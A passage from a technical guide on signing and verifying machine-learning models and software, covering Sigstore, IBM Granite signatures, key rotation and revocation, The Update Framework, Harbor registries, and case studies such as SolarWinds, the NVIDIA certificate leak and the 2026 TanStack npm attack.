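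This is much easier for publishers, but it concentrates trust in the hub. If intruders took over Kaggle, they could probably sign a model in any user's name. The design also records every signature in a public log, so a publisher that monitored the log could notice a signature it had not made.

CoSAI divides the adoption of signing into three maturity levels:

| Level | What it covers | What the insurer might do |
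|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artefact integrity | Who signed the model, and whether the files have changed | Sign the claims model |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | How the model relates to the signed models and other components it came from | Link the claims model to the signed copy of the model it started from |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | Signed details of the model's development, properties and compliance, which automatic rules can check | Refuse a claims model without a signed test score above 90% |

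NGC's signatures belong to the first level, which is enough for a gate that refuses unsigned models. The higher levels allow stricter rules, but the OMS tools did not yet support all of them in 2025. Maruseac and colleagues wrote that the format would later support a section for extra fields, and CoSAI wrote that future releases of the signing library were intended to add signed provenance.

CoSAI expects difficulties when organisations at different levels exchange models. For example, a bank at level 3 might want to use a model from a supplier at level 1, which has no signed training records. CoSAI says the bank's system should "gracefully degrade", checking what is available while keeping appropriate guarantees.

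This is practical, but if the gate accepts a bare signature whenever the training records are missing, an attacker could get a model that would fail the stricter check accepted by deleting its records. The bank would do better to specify in advance which suppliers may use the weaker rule.

Voluntary industry guidance now includes verifying models at deployment. In the paper its governing board approved in September 2025, CoSAI writes that users must verify a model at each phase of its use. In April 2025, Google recommended checking signatures whenever someone uploads a model to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it as the starting point for further training.

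CoSAI also wants model hubs to verify signatures between upload and download. It suggests that hubs could reject models with invalid or incomplete signatures, or with files missing from the manifest.

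## IBM Granite: how signing keys are held and replaced

IBM signed Granite 4.0, a release in its family of open language models, through Sigstore, using keys that the signing tool discards after one use. IBM therefore avoided the need to protect a long-term private key. A publisher that signs with a certificate, as NVIDIA does, has to keep the matching private key secret for as long as customers trust the certificate. When it released Granite 4.0, IBM described signing every checkpoint on Hugging Face as a new practice. It signed under the email address granite.preview@ibm.com.

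IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives Sigstore instructions for Granite 4.2 and earlier, and a certificate check for version 5.0 and later. Customers who use both old and new models therefore need to handle two kinds of signature.

### Signing with a login

Sigstore handles the login through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind "log in with Google" buttons, and runs two services of its own. Fulcio is a certificate authority, and Rekor is a public log of signatures. Newman and Salazar, in *Life of a Sigstore signature*, signed a small text file and saved the messages that the tool exchanged with these services. For a model, the steps are:

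1. The signer logs in with an identity provider, a service that checks who people are. Google and Microsoft are examples, and IBM runs its own.
2. The provider returns an identity token, a signed message that contains the signer's email address. Newman and Salazar's token expired after one minute. It also named Sigstore as the only intended recipient, so a thief could not use it to read their email.
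3. The signing tool generates a new private key and public key in memory. The private key never reaches the disk, and Sigstore never receives it.
4. The tool sends Fulcio the token and the public key, along with a short piece of data signed with the private key. This proves that the signer has the private key. Without it, someone could get a certificate that linked their own email address to another person's public key.
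5. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate containing the email address, the provider's name and the public key. It also adds the certificate to a public log of certificates. The certificate lasts ten minutes.
6. The tool signs the model's manifest with the private key.
7. The tool sends the signature, the certificate and a digest to Rekor, which returns a signed receipt. The tool saves the receipt in the signature file. The model itself stays with the signer.
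8. The tool discards the private key.

Fulcio accepts tokens only from providers on its list. Berger (2024), an IBM engineer, asked Sigstore to add IBM's login server, and Sigstore did so in January 2025. In a test that month, Berger received a certificate valid for ten minutes.

Berger said that under the new arrangement a person could log in and sign, or a program could sign automatically using a client secret, which is in effect a password for the program. The second option removes the signing key but leaves another secret to protect, because someone who stole the client secret could probably get tokens from IBM's server and sign as that program.

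### Why a signature outlives its certificate

Newman and Salazar's certificate expired at midnight, but their signature is still good. The table uses their real times and adds an invented check six months later:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2022, 23:50:00 | The provider issues the token, the certificate becomes valid and Rekor records the signature |
| 20 October 2022, 23:51:00 | The token expires |
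| 21 October 2022, 00:00:00 | The certificate expires |
| 20 April 2023 | A customer verifies the signature |

In April, the customer's tool checks whether the time in Rekor's receipt falls within the certificate's ten-minute validity period. Rekor recorded the signature at 23:50:00, when the certificate was valid, so the check passes. The date of the check doesn't matter as long as the tool still trusts the log's public key.

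If an attacker somehow recovered the private key in January 2023, they could sign a malicious file with it, but verification would fail because Rekor would record the signature months after the certificate expired.

This argument depends on the recorded time being correct. Sigstore's *Timestamps* acknowledges that in the first version of Rekor, the time comes from Rekor's clock and someone could change it later without detection. An attacker who had an old private key and control of Rekor could therefore backdate a signature. In version 2, a separate timestamp authority signs the time, so the attacker would have to take over that service instead. Customers can also choose a timestamp authority that Sigstore does not run.

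### What the verifier has to pin

Anyone with a Google account can get a genuine Sigstore certificate and sign a model. A gate therefore has to pin the signer, which means storing in advance exactly whose signature it will accept. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, the command looks roughly like this:

```
model_signing verify sigstore ./granite \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com \
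  --identity_provider "$IBM_LOGIN_SERVER"
```

The last two lines pin the email address and its issuer, the provider that confirmed it. The gate needs both, because several providers can confirm an email address. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists GitHub, Google and Microsoft among them.

| What the gate pins | Whose signature it could wrongly accept |
|---|---|
| Neither | Anyone's |
| Only the email address | Someone who tricked or broke into any provider on Fulcio's list and got a token for IBM's address |
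| Only IBM's login server | Anyone with an account there, such as Berger, whose test certificate contained a personal IBM address |
| Both | Someone who took over the Granite account, IBM's login server or Fulcio itself |

Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, used to let people leave out these two values. Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* announced that verification would require both.

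IBM's instructions give the email address in lower case in the text but as Granite.Preview@ibm.com in the command. A case-sensitive comparison would treat the two as different signers, so copying the command is safest.

The Granite address looks like a shared account. If it is, outsiders can tell from the certificate that someone at IBM signed the model, but not who. IBM would have to check its own login records to find out.

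Programs can also have identities, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training workflow itself request a certificate and sign the model. For a workflow on GitHub, the identity includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. If the insurer set the gate to accept only models signed by the company's training workflow on the main branch, the gate would refuse a model from an engineer's edited copy on another branch.

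Pinning cannot stop an attacker who logs in as the right signer. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends two-factor login for every account that signs, but Sigstore has no way to check whether an account uses it. The attacker's signature would still appear in the public log, but IBM would have to look for it because Fulcio does not monitor the log for its users. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security firm's work on a tool that alerts people when their identity appears in the log.

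### Keeping a long-lived key

Some organisations cannot or do not want to use a public signing service. Rekor's log is permanent and shows the signer's email address and the time of each signature. An insurer, for example, might prefer not to publish how often it updates its claims model.

One alternative is a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores a private key and signs data without releasing the key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents support for HSMs through PKCS #11, a standard interface to them. The signer gives the tool the key's location and a PIN, and exports the public key to a file for the deployment checks. An attacker who takes over the signing computer can probably use the device to create signatures, especially if the PIN is in a file on the same computer, which the tool allows. But the attacker cannot copy the key and keep using it after losing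 access.

A cloud key service works similarly, except that a cloud company runs the hardware and the customer's account permissions determine who can sign. Cosign has built-in support for key services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The model-signing tool's documentation lists no such option, but Amazon also rents out HSMs that use the PKCS #11 interface.

A company can also run its own certificate authority. Each signer has a private key and a certificate from the authority, and the gates store only the authority's root certificate. The company can therefore add a signer without updating the gates, but anyone who controls the authority can create a signer that every gate will accept.

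| Method | Who can sign | What an attacker must steal or take over | What must stay online | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore's public service | Anyone who can log in as the pinned identity | That login, its provider or Fulcio | The provider, Fulcio and Rekor, for signing | Can verify but not sign |
| HSM | Anyone with access to the device and its PIN | Access to the device and its PIN | The device, for signing | Can sign and verify |
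| Cloud key service | Accounts with permission to use the key | The credentials of one such account | The cloud service, for signing | Can verify but not sign |
| Company certificate authority | Anyone with a certificate from the authority and its private key | A signer's private key or the authority | The authority, for issuing certificates | Can sign and verify |

Sigstore aims to keep its public log, Rekor, available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, the insurer could not sign an urgent fix. It could still verify models it had already signed, because each signature file contains Rekor's receipt.

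An isolated gate needs its own copy of Sigstore's public keys, which change over time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that Sigstore will periodically start a new log and close the old one. Unless someone copied the new log's key into the isolated network, the gate would refuse every model signed since the change, even though nothing was wrong with them.

A company that wants to use Sigstore's method without its public service can run a private copy. According to Improving, a software consultancy, many organisations run their own Fulcio to choose which identity providers it trusts. The model-signing tool has a setting for private copies. A private copy would also let the insurer sign on an isolated network, but the insurer would have to run and protect all the services itself.

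### IBM's newer certificates

For Granite 5.0 and later, IBM uses a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. IBM does not explain the change. The customer downloads DigiCert's root certificate and runs the certificate version of the verification command.

DigiCert issues certificates to many other companies, so a valid chain back to its root doesn't establish that IBM signed the model. IBM therefore publishes three certificate fingerprints that must appear in the output. One belongs to DigiCert's root, and the other two presumably belong to IBM's own certificate and an intermediate certificate that links it to the root.

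The command in IBM's instructions prints the fingerprints but does not compare them with the expected values, so the customer has to do that. A gate that checked only whether the command succeeded could accept a model signed by another DigiCert customer. This is much the same mistake as pinning the login server but not the email address. The insurer's gate would need a short script that reads the fingerprints and refuses the model if IBM's are missing.

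Red Hat distributes a Granite 3.1 model as a container image with another kind of signature, which customers verify with Red Hat's fixed public key. A deployment check that accepted only IBM's email identity would refuse this copy.

The insurer could verify outside models once, when they arrive, and then sign them with its own key. Its gates would then need only one rule, instead of a separate rule for each publisher's method. But if the arrival check passed a bad model by mistake, the insurer would sign it and every gate would accept it.

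### Separating the trainer, the approver and the deployer

Wherever the insurer keeps its keys, it also has to decide who may use them. If one engineer can train a model, approve it and start it, that engineer can put a malicious model into production alone. Separation of duties means splitting these powers among several people, so that they would have to conspire to do this.

CoSAI recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication. The insurer could arrange its signatures in the same way:

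- The training job signs the finished model's root digest.
- An approver tests the model and signs a statement that the model with this digest may handle customers' claims.
- The deployer chooses a model and asks the cluster to run it, but has no signing key.

The production gate requires both signatures on the same digest. If a trainer hides a fault in the model, the approver may still find it. If an approver substitutes a different model, that model will lack the training signature. The deployer cannot introduce an unapproved model but could still start an outdated version.

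The separation can fail even when the signatures are valid. If both keys are in one cloud account, its administrator can probably use either of them. Two keys on the same laptop provide little more protection than one. The gate's list of trusted signers also needs protecting, since anyone who can change it without review can add their own key. Google requires a second person to review policy changes in Binary Authorization for Borg, and the same rule would work here.

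### A key hierarchy with an offline root

The insurer now needs several keys, and it may want separate ones for its test and production environments. A hierarchy makes these easier to manage:

```
Root key (offline)
├── Test authority
│   └── research group's signing key
└── Production authority
    ├── training key
    └── approval key
```

The root key signs a certificate for each authority, and each authority signs certificates for the keys below it. The insurer keeps the root key on a computer with no network connection, perhaps locked in a safe, and uses it only to create or replace an authority. It uses the authorities and signing keys for daily work.

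The production gate should trust only the production authority. A stolen research key would then work only on the test servers. If the gate trusted the root, a simple chain check would also accept the research key, because that key's certificate leads back to the root. The gate must also distinguish the training key from the approval key, or one person could supply both signatures.

The root can also sign the list of authorities that the gates should trust. When the insurer replaces the production authority, it publishes a new list, which the gates accept because they can verify the root's signature.

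Sigstore distributes its own public keys in this way. Its root consists of five offline keys, held by people at different companies and academic institutions, and changing the top-level keys requires signatures from three of them. Sigstore can therefore still make changes after losing two keys, and a thief would have to steal at least three to do so. Splitting the root matters because an attacker who controlled it could impersonate every Sigstore service, and the administrators could not recover without regaining control of it.

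### Replacing a key on schedule

Organisations replace long-lived keys from time to time, partly because a key may have leaked without anyone noticing. A known theft calls for faster action, but a planned rotation can be gradual. The insurer might use this schedule:

| Date | Action | Keys the gates trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Add the new public key to every gate | Old and new |
| 15 March | Start signing new models with the new key | Old and new |
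| By 31 May | Re-sign older models that are still in use | Old and new |
| 1 June | Start a dry run that logs every model the new key alone would not admit | Old and new |
| 15 June | Remove the old public key | New only |

The gates must accept the new key before signers start using it. If the insurer began signing with the new key on 1 March but didn't update the gates until 15 March, the gates would refuse every new model for two weeks. When Sigstore introduced version 2 of its Rekor log, it likewise sent the new log's public key to verification tools first and planned to wait for users to upgrade before directing signers to the new log.

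Before re-signing a model, the insurer should check its old signature. Otherwise, if someone had altered a stored model since 2025, the re-signing script would give the altered copy a valid signature. During the overlap, it would also be sensible to keep the second signature file outside the model's folder, because a strict check refuses files not in the manifest.

Staff can easily miss a model when re-signing. Suppose the insurer started a claims server in April with a model signed by the old key, and nobody re-signed that model. Removing the old key on 15 June has no visible effect, because the gate checks a pod only when there is an attempt to start it. On 3 August the machine running the server fails. Kubernetes tries to start a replacement pod on another machine, the gate refuses it, and claims are no longer sorted. The staff on duty see a hardware failure and may take a while to connect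 the outage with a key removed seven weeks earlier.

The same thing could happen without any failure if Kubernetes tried to add more copies of the server to handle heavy traffic. The existing copies would keep working, but the gate would reject the new ones.

Chainguard's *So you want to check image signatures in Kubernetes…?* warns about this problem with container images. It recommends checking running programs continuously, much as Google does daily on Borg, and doing a dry run before each policy change. The advice is sound, though Chainguard sells a product that addresses the problem. The insurer's June dry run would have to include the models already running, because a dry run of only new requests would miss a server that had been up since April.

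Sigstore's short-lived certificates avoid most of this work. Sigstore's *Security Model* notes that with long-term certificates, signers must re-sign everything before the old certificate expires, often after a long period of signing with both the old and new certificates. Sigstore signatures don't need to be renewed, because the log's receipt shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

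IBM's newer signatures may lose this advantage. According to an open feature request at Sigstore, the model-signing library does not support trusted timestamps for ordinary certificates, so a customer has no independent proof that the signer used the certificate before it expired. The request describes this as a problem for organisations that must keep models for five to ten years or more.

IBM's change of signing method is a kind of rotation. iMagazine's *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026) reported the release of Granite 4.2 in August 2026, and IBM's instructions list that version under the old method, Sigstore. They list PatchTST-FM-r2, a forecasting model that IBM Research published on 9 September, under the new one. IBM has kept the Sigstore instructions for older models, which suggests that it did not re-sign them.

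A gate with a rule only for the Granite email identity will refuse the newer models until someone adds a rule for the certificate. The email rule should cover only Granite 4.2 and earlier, and the certificate rule only 5.0 and later. If the gate accepted either signature on any Granite model, an attacker who took over the old email account could sign a fake Granite 5.0 and get it past the gate.

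## SolarWinds and NVIDIA: malicious software with valid signatures

A deployment check can apply its rules correctly and still admit malware, because an attacker may have a genuine signature from an approved signer. Two well-known attacks on ordinary software led to malware with such signatures. Intruders at SolarWinds altered a program while the company was building it, and the company signed the result. Thieves took code-signing certificates from NVIDIA, and malware signed with them appeared within days.

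### SolarWinds: altered during the build

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. According to Krebs on Security (2021), intruders first tried their method with test code, which went to customers in an October 2019 Orion update. By February 2020 they were inserting a real backdoor, known as Sunburst.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms that investigated the attack, describes the malware that did this on a SolarWinds build server:

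1. Every second, it looked for the Microsoft tool that compiles programs.
2. When it found the tool running, it checked whether the tool was building Orion.
3. If so, it compared one source file with an expected digest, to make sure the replacement would fit, and saved a copy of the original.
4. It put a version containing the backdoor in the file's place, and the tool compiled that version.
5. When the build finished, it restored the original file.

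An engineer who read the source file before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the program and sent it out as a normal update. Vumetric (2021) reports that as many as 18,000 customers received the backdoor, although according to SecurityWeek only a few hundred of them interested the attackers. The victims included the US Treasury and Microsoft.

Testing the update for a few days would probably not have revealed the backdoor, which stayed dormant for up to two weeks, according to FireEye's *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (2021). FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, first published its findings on 13 December 2020, about ten months after the intruders began inserting the backdoor.

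The insurer's training platform could suffer a similar attack. An intruder might swap a training data file as a run starts and restore the original afterwards. If the platform computed the data's digest before the swap, its signed provenance would describe clean data that the run never used. The platform should therefore compute the digest from the bytes that the training job reads.

### NVIDIA: expired certificates that still worked

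In early 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the first 20 gigabytes the group leaked included two code-signing certificates. According to Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022), at least two programs that carried NVIDIA's signature but were not written by NVIDIA soon appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files.

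The two certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018. But Windows made an exception for drivers, the programs that operate hardware and have deep access to the computer. It accepted a driver if the signer's certificate was issued before 29 July 2015 and led back to a supported certificate authority. The exception presumably kept old hardware working.

The older certificate, valid from 2011, clearly qualified. The newer one dated from 2015, so whether it qualified under this rule depended on the month. *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Bill Demirkapi, a security specialist who drew attention to the leak, said Windows still allowed both for signing drivers.

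A certificate's expiry date is only useful if the verifier enforces it. A deployment check that makes an exception for old models should list each model's digest, because an exception for expired certificates would also allow anything a thief later signs with them.

### Hijacked pipelines in 2026

An attacker gains little by stealing Sigstore's short-lived keys, but can still take over the process that requests them. This happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a family of software libraries on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes.

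The attackers had planted code in a cache, a store of files that the project's automated jobs reuse to save time. When the genuine release job ran, it loaded the planted code, which copied the job's identity token from memory. The attackers used the token to publish their packages and sign them through Sigstore. The attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch, so a deployment check that required all three would have accepted the packages.

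Several reports described these packages as having valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, which requires strong isolation between builds. SANS Internet Storm Center called it the first documented npm attack of this kind. SLSA (2026) agrees that the signatures were valid but says the build platform did not meet Level 3. At that level, one build cannot put false entries in another's cache, and no build can access the platform's signing secrets. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. SLSA's account is more convincing because the attack depended on the lack of this isolation. Whoever runs a gate should therefore decide which builders meet a level instead of inferring it from a valid attestation.

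In September an attacker used a stolen maintainer account to change the source code and release workflow of another npm package, dforge-mcp. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the malicious release had valid provenance and stayed the latest version for about 35 minutes. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, concluded: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

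All of these cases involve ordinary software. The worm that began with TanStack also reached a library from the AI company Mistral, but the library was for calling Mistral's models and did not contain their weights. The paper *Position*, which argues that machine-learning models have a supply-chain problem, warns that attackers can replace a model with malware and reports that they have already exploited some of the risks it discusses. It is unclear whether anyone has distributed a malicious model with its publisher's valid signature. Few publishers signed models before 2025, so attackers have had little need for a valid signature.

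### What would have stopped each attack

| Defence | SolarWinds: altered build | TanStack: hijacked release job | dforge-mcp: malicious source | NVIDIA: stolen certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated build on a fresh machine | Probably, if the fresh machine was clean | Yes | No | No |
| Two independent builds that must match | Yes, if the intruders reached only one | Yes | No, both would contain the malicious code | Yes, if the gate required both builders' signatures |
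| Second person reviews the source | No, the stored source was clean | No, the planted code was in the cache | Yes, if the reviewer spotted it | No |
| Second signer with a separate key | Only if that signer found the backdoor | Only if that signer found the malware | Only if that signer found the malware | Yes |
| Monitoring a public signature log | No, SolarWinds expected the signature | Yes, but after publication | Yes, but after publication | Only if the gate required a log entry |

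Isolation works best if a separate system signs the provenance, as at Google, and the person who requested the build can't access that system. The insurer's training script would then have no access to the signing key, but the insurer would have to trust whoever controlled the signing system. SLSA makes this point about GitHub, where projects can reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow, which shifts trust from each developer to the people who control it.

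Independent builds are harder for models than for programs. Two companies can often compile the same source code and get identical files. But during training, chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round the result of each addition, the order can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. After billions of such operations, two training runs can easily produce different weights, and therefore different digests, even if nobody tampered with either run. The insurer could still build the model's container twice and compare the results, but it could check the training only by comparing how the two models behave, which might miss a backdoor.

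Requiring extra signers helps if a signing key is stolen, but it can create false confidence if the build is compromised. If three managers at SolarWinds had each signed whatever the build server produced, the backdoored software would have had three valid signatures. Each signer needs to check something separately, such as the source, the build or the test results.

Monitoring catches misuse only after it happens, but it can limit the damage. Both TanStack release runs that published malware ended in failure because the project's tests had found a problem. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. A public log is less useful against a thief with a long-lived key, who can sign files on their own computer without recording them, so the gate has to refuse any signature that lacks a log entry.

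### Revoking a stolen key

Revocation means telling verifiers to stop trusting a key or certificate before it expires. A certificate authority can publish a signed list of the certificates it has cancelled, or answer queries about a particular one. No certificate authority vouches for a plain public key, so someone has to remove the key from every deployment check that trusts it.

Deployment gates also have to check whether a signing certificate has been revoked or has expired. Venafi, which sells certificate-management software, quotes a specialist who said after the NVIDIA theft that some Windows security mechanisms, including the check on drivers, did not enforce revocation or expiry. If a gate accepts signatures when it cannot reach the revocation list, a thief who can block its network connection can keep using a revoked certificate.

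Suppose someone steals the insurer's approval key. The insurer discovers the theft on 20 May and establishes that the key was safe until 10 May. It has three models signed with that key:

| Model | Time of signing, from a trusted timestamp | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claims model | 2 March | Accept it, because the signature predates the theft |
| Fraud model | 14 May | Refuse it until the insurer confirms who signed it |
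| Letter-summary model | None | Refuse it until the insurer checks and re-signs it |

Without a trusted timestamp, the insurer cannot tell an old signature from a new one, because a thief can write any date into a file. If the date of the theft is uncertain, the insurer should use the earliest plausible date.

Re-signing a model takes more care after a key theft than during a planned key rotation. The old signature on the letter-summary model no longer proves anything, since the thief could have made it. The insurer should compare the model's digest with a record the thief could not have changed, such as an offline backup or a signature from the training job's separate key. If the digests match, the insurer can sign the model with the new approval key.

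Revoking a certificate immediately can disable good software along with the bad. OpenAI faced this problem twice in 2026. On 31 March a workflow that signed its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular programming library. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the attackers had probably not obtained its signing certificate but treated it as stolen. The company released apps signed with a new certificate and gave users until 8 May to install them before it revoked the old one.

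The delay was reasonable because Macs also check for notarisation, Apple's separate approval of an app. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under the old certificate, so Macs would by default block any new app that a thief signed with it. Existing genuine apps kept working. OpenAI also reviewed past notarisations and found no unexpected ones.

The TanStack attack began three days after that deadline. It reached two OpenAI employees' computers and, through them, code repositories that contained signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a second round of re-signing, with revocation set for 12 June. The company found no misuse of its certificates in either case.

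The insurer has no equivalent of Apple, but it could get a similar effect with a temporary list of models whose digests it had verified. Its gates would accept the old key only for models on that list. The insurer could then re-sign them over a few weeks without stopping its servers.

Timestamps only help if the software that checks them is correct. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen identity token keep signing indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key, for which a single fixed signature is valid for every file. The attacker could get a certificate for that key, timestamp the fixed signature during the ten minutes the certificate was valid, and attach the certificate, signature and timestamp to new malware months later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore released fixes the same day. Deployment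 checks that still run older verification tools need the update.

### The Update Framework

Revocation deals with keys that can no longer be trusted, but an attacker can also distribute an old file whose signature is still valid. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing software safely, addresses both problems. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its public keys.

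TUF gives four roles separate keys, so that stealing one key does not give an attacker control of everything. Each role signs a small file with a version number and an expiry date:

| Role | What its file contains | Where the insurer would keep the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline |
| Targets | The names, sizes and digests of approved models | Offline |
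| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and usually the digest of the current snapshot file | Online, so that a program can re-sign it often |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay online. A thief who has only that key could at most hide new releases for a while. The thief could not approve a model, because the targets role does that.

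A role can also require a threshold of signatures, as Sigstore does for its root. Suppose the insurer requires signatures from any two of three keys. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. This calculation doesn't hold if one break-in could reach all three keys.

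Thresholds also protect the replacement of root keys. A new root file must meet both the old file's signature threshold and its own. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new keys. A gate that has been offline for a year downloads every root file it missed and checks them in order. If a thief gets enough root keys to meet the threshold, the gates can no longer rely on this process, and the insurer has to deliver new root keys to every gate by another route.

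### An old model with a valid signature

Suppose version 3 of the insurer's claims model approves any claim if the letter contains a certain phrase, and version 4 fixes this fault. An attacker who takes over the model registry can carry out a rollback attack by serving version 3 to a new claims server. The attacker needs no keys because the insurer signed version 3, so a gate that checks only the signature accepts it.

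With TUF, the insurer removes version 3 from the targets file when it approves version 4. A program re-signs the timestamp file every day, and each signed copy expires after two days. The gate keeps a record of the last files it accepted: timestamp 118, snapshot 41 and targets 17.

| What the attacker serves | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 under version 4's name, with the current TUF files | The digest does not match targets 17 | Refuse |
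| Version 3 with targets 16, but the current snapshot and timestamp | Snapshot 41 calls for targets 17 | Refuse |
| Version 3 with all of last month's TUF files, including timestamp 87 | 87 is lower than 118 | Refuse and report a possible rollback |
| Version 4 and the current TUF files, over and over, to hide a later version 5 | Nothing is wrong until timestamp 118 expires | Refuse after at most two days and report a possible freeze |

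This works only if the insurer removes version 3 from the list. If both versions stayed in targets 17, anyone who could edit a deployment request could ask for version 3 by name and get it.

The version comparison also requires a record of the versions already accepted. A newly installed gate has no record of timestamp 118, so it has nothing to compare with 87. It would still refuse last month's files because they have expired. But if the insurer withdrew version 3 this morning, the attacker could give the new gate yesterday's files until they expired. It makes sense to keep the record in one protected place that every gate can read, instead of on servers that Kubernetes regularly replaces.

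Short expiry dates shorten this window but make outages more likely. If the program that re-signs the timestamp file breaks on a Friday evening, the gates could start refusing every new deployment by Sunday evening, even though all the models are fine. TUF lets each organisation decide how to respond to such errors. A two-week expiry would give the insurer's staff plenty of time to fix the program, but it would also let an attacker hide an urgent update for two weeks.

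The insurer may sometimes want to return to an older model, for example if version 4 turns out to reject valid claims and version 2 did not. It can sign version 18 of the TUF targets file with model version 2 on the list, then publish new snapshot and timestamp files. The gates accept the older model because the version numbers of the TUF files still go up.

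## Harbor: a registry that refuses to serve unsigned artefacts

NVIDIA leaves it to customers to refuse unsigned models, but a registry can also refuse to serve them. Harbor, an open-source registry that companies run on their own servers, groups artefacts into projects, and each project has a setting that blocks downloads of unsigned artefacts. The setting applies to every machine that downloads from the project, with nothing to install on those machines. However, Harbor checks only that an artefact has a signature, not who signed it.

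### Packing a model for the registry

Harbor's developers designed it for container images, so it can store a model only in the same format, which the Open Container Initiative (OCI) defines. An OCI artefact consists of layers that hold the content, a small config file that describes it, and a manifest that lists the layers and the config file with their sizes and digests.

ModelPack is a specification for packing models this way. It belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the body that hosts Kubernetes, and CNCF (2025) describes it as vendor-neutral. Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, pack a small language model with a ModelPack tool called modctl. The insurer could pack its claims model with the same commands and then sign it with Cosign:

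1. `modctl modelfile generate` writes a short text file that sorts the folder's contents into weights, settings and code. An engineer can edit this file.
2. `modctl build` turns the files into layers, computes their digests and writes the manifest.
3. `modctl push` uploads everything to Harbor under a name such as claims-model:v4.
4. `cosign sign` signs the manifest's digest and uploads the signature.

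With invented digests, Harbor would then hold roughly this:

```
claims-model:v4                  manifest digest 8f1d…
  config  model.config.v1          5b20…  (describes the model)
  layer   weight.v1.raw            a37e…  (weights.safetensors)
  layer   weight.config.v1.raw     e48a…  (config.json)
  layer   weight.config.v1.raw     05bd…  (tokenizer.json)

  attached: Cosign signature on 8f1d…
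```

The second column gives each part's media type, a label that software uses to identify what the part contains. Docker, the company that popularised containers, explains that the manifest's digest identifies the whole artefact, so Cosign only has to sign that one value. A sample signature from Vasilev, Harbor's community manager, contains only that digest, the image's name and a label for the type of signature.

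The Cosign signature covers the package, while an OMS signature covers the files in a folder. Once a server has unpacked the claims model onto its disk, rechecking the Cosign signature requires the OCI manifest as well as the unpacked files. The insurer could use both by signing the folder with OMS, packing the OMS signature file with the model, and signing the package with Cosign.

Other tools produce similar packages. KitOps, which VMware describes as a higher-level option, has a `kit` command that packs the model, datasets, code and metadata listed in a file called a Kitfile. According to CNCF's *Advancing AI model interoperability with Docker and ModelPack* (2026), Docker's own tool for running models also uses OCI artefacts but gives the parts different media types. Harbor should be able to store all of these, but a program written for one set of media types may not be able to load a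 model packed with another.

### A download request

When a claims server needs version 4, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The server logs in to Harbor and asks for the manifest of claims-model:v4.
2. Harbor checks that the server's account may download from the project.
3. If the project's administrator has ticked the Cosign box, Harbor looks for a Cosign signature among the files attached to the artefact.
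4. If there is none, Harbor returns an error. Otherwise it sends the manifest.
5. The server downloads each layer listed in the manifest and compares its digest with the listed one.

Harbor refuses the request before the server has received the list of layers, so the server normally downloads none of the model. In *Harbor, Cosign, and Kyverno*, Zoller (2022) tried this with an unsigned container image. A direct download failed with the message "The image is not signed in Cosign." When Kubernetes tried to start a pod from the image, the error was "412 Precondition Failed", which could puzzle the staff on duty because it doesn't mention signatures.

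Harbor also has a box for Notation, another signing tool. If the administrator ticks both boxes, an artefact needs both kinds of signature.

The setting does not stop anyone from uploading an unsigned artefact, and hardly could, because Cosign attaches its signature to an artefact that is already in the registry. This order complicates copying between registries. Harbor's *Sign Artifacts with Cosign or Notation* explains that a copy cannot start automatically on upload, because Harbor doesn't release the artefact without its signature and the signature can't be copied before the artefact. Copies have to run on a schedule or be started by hand.

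### Any signature will do

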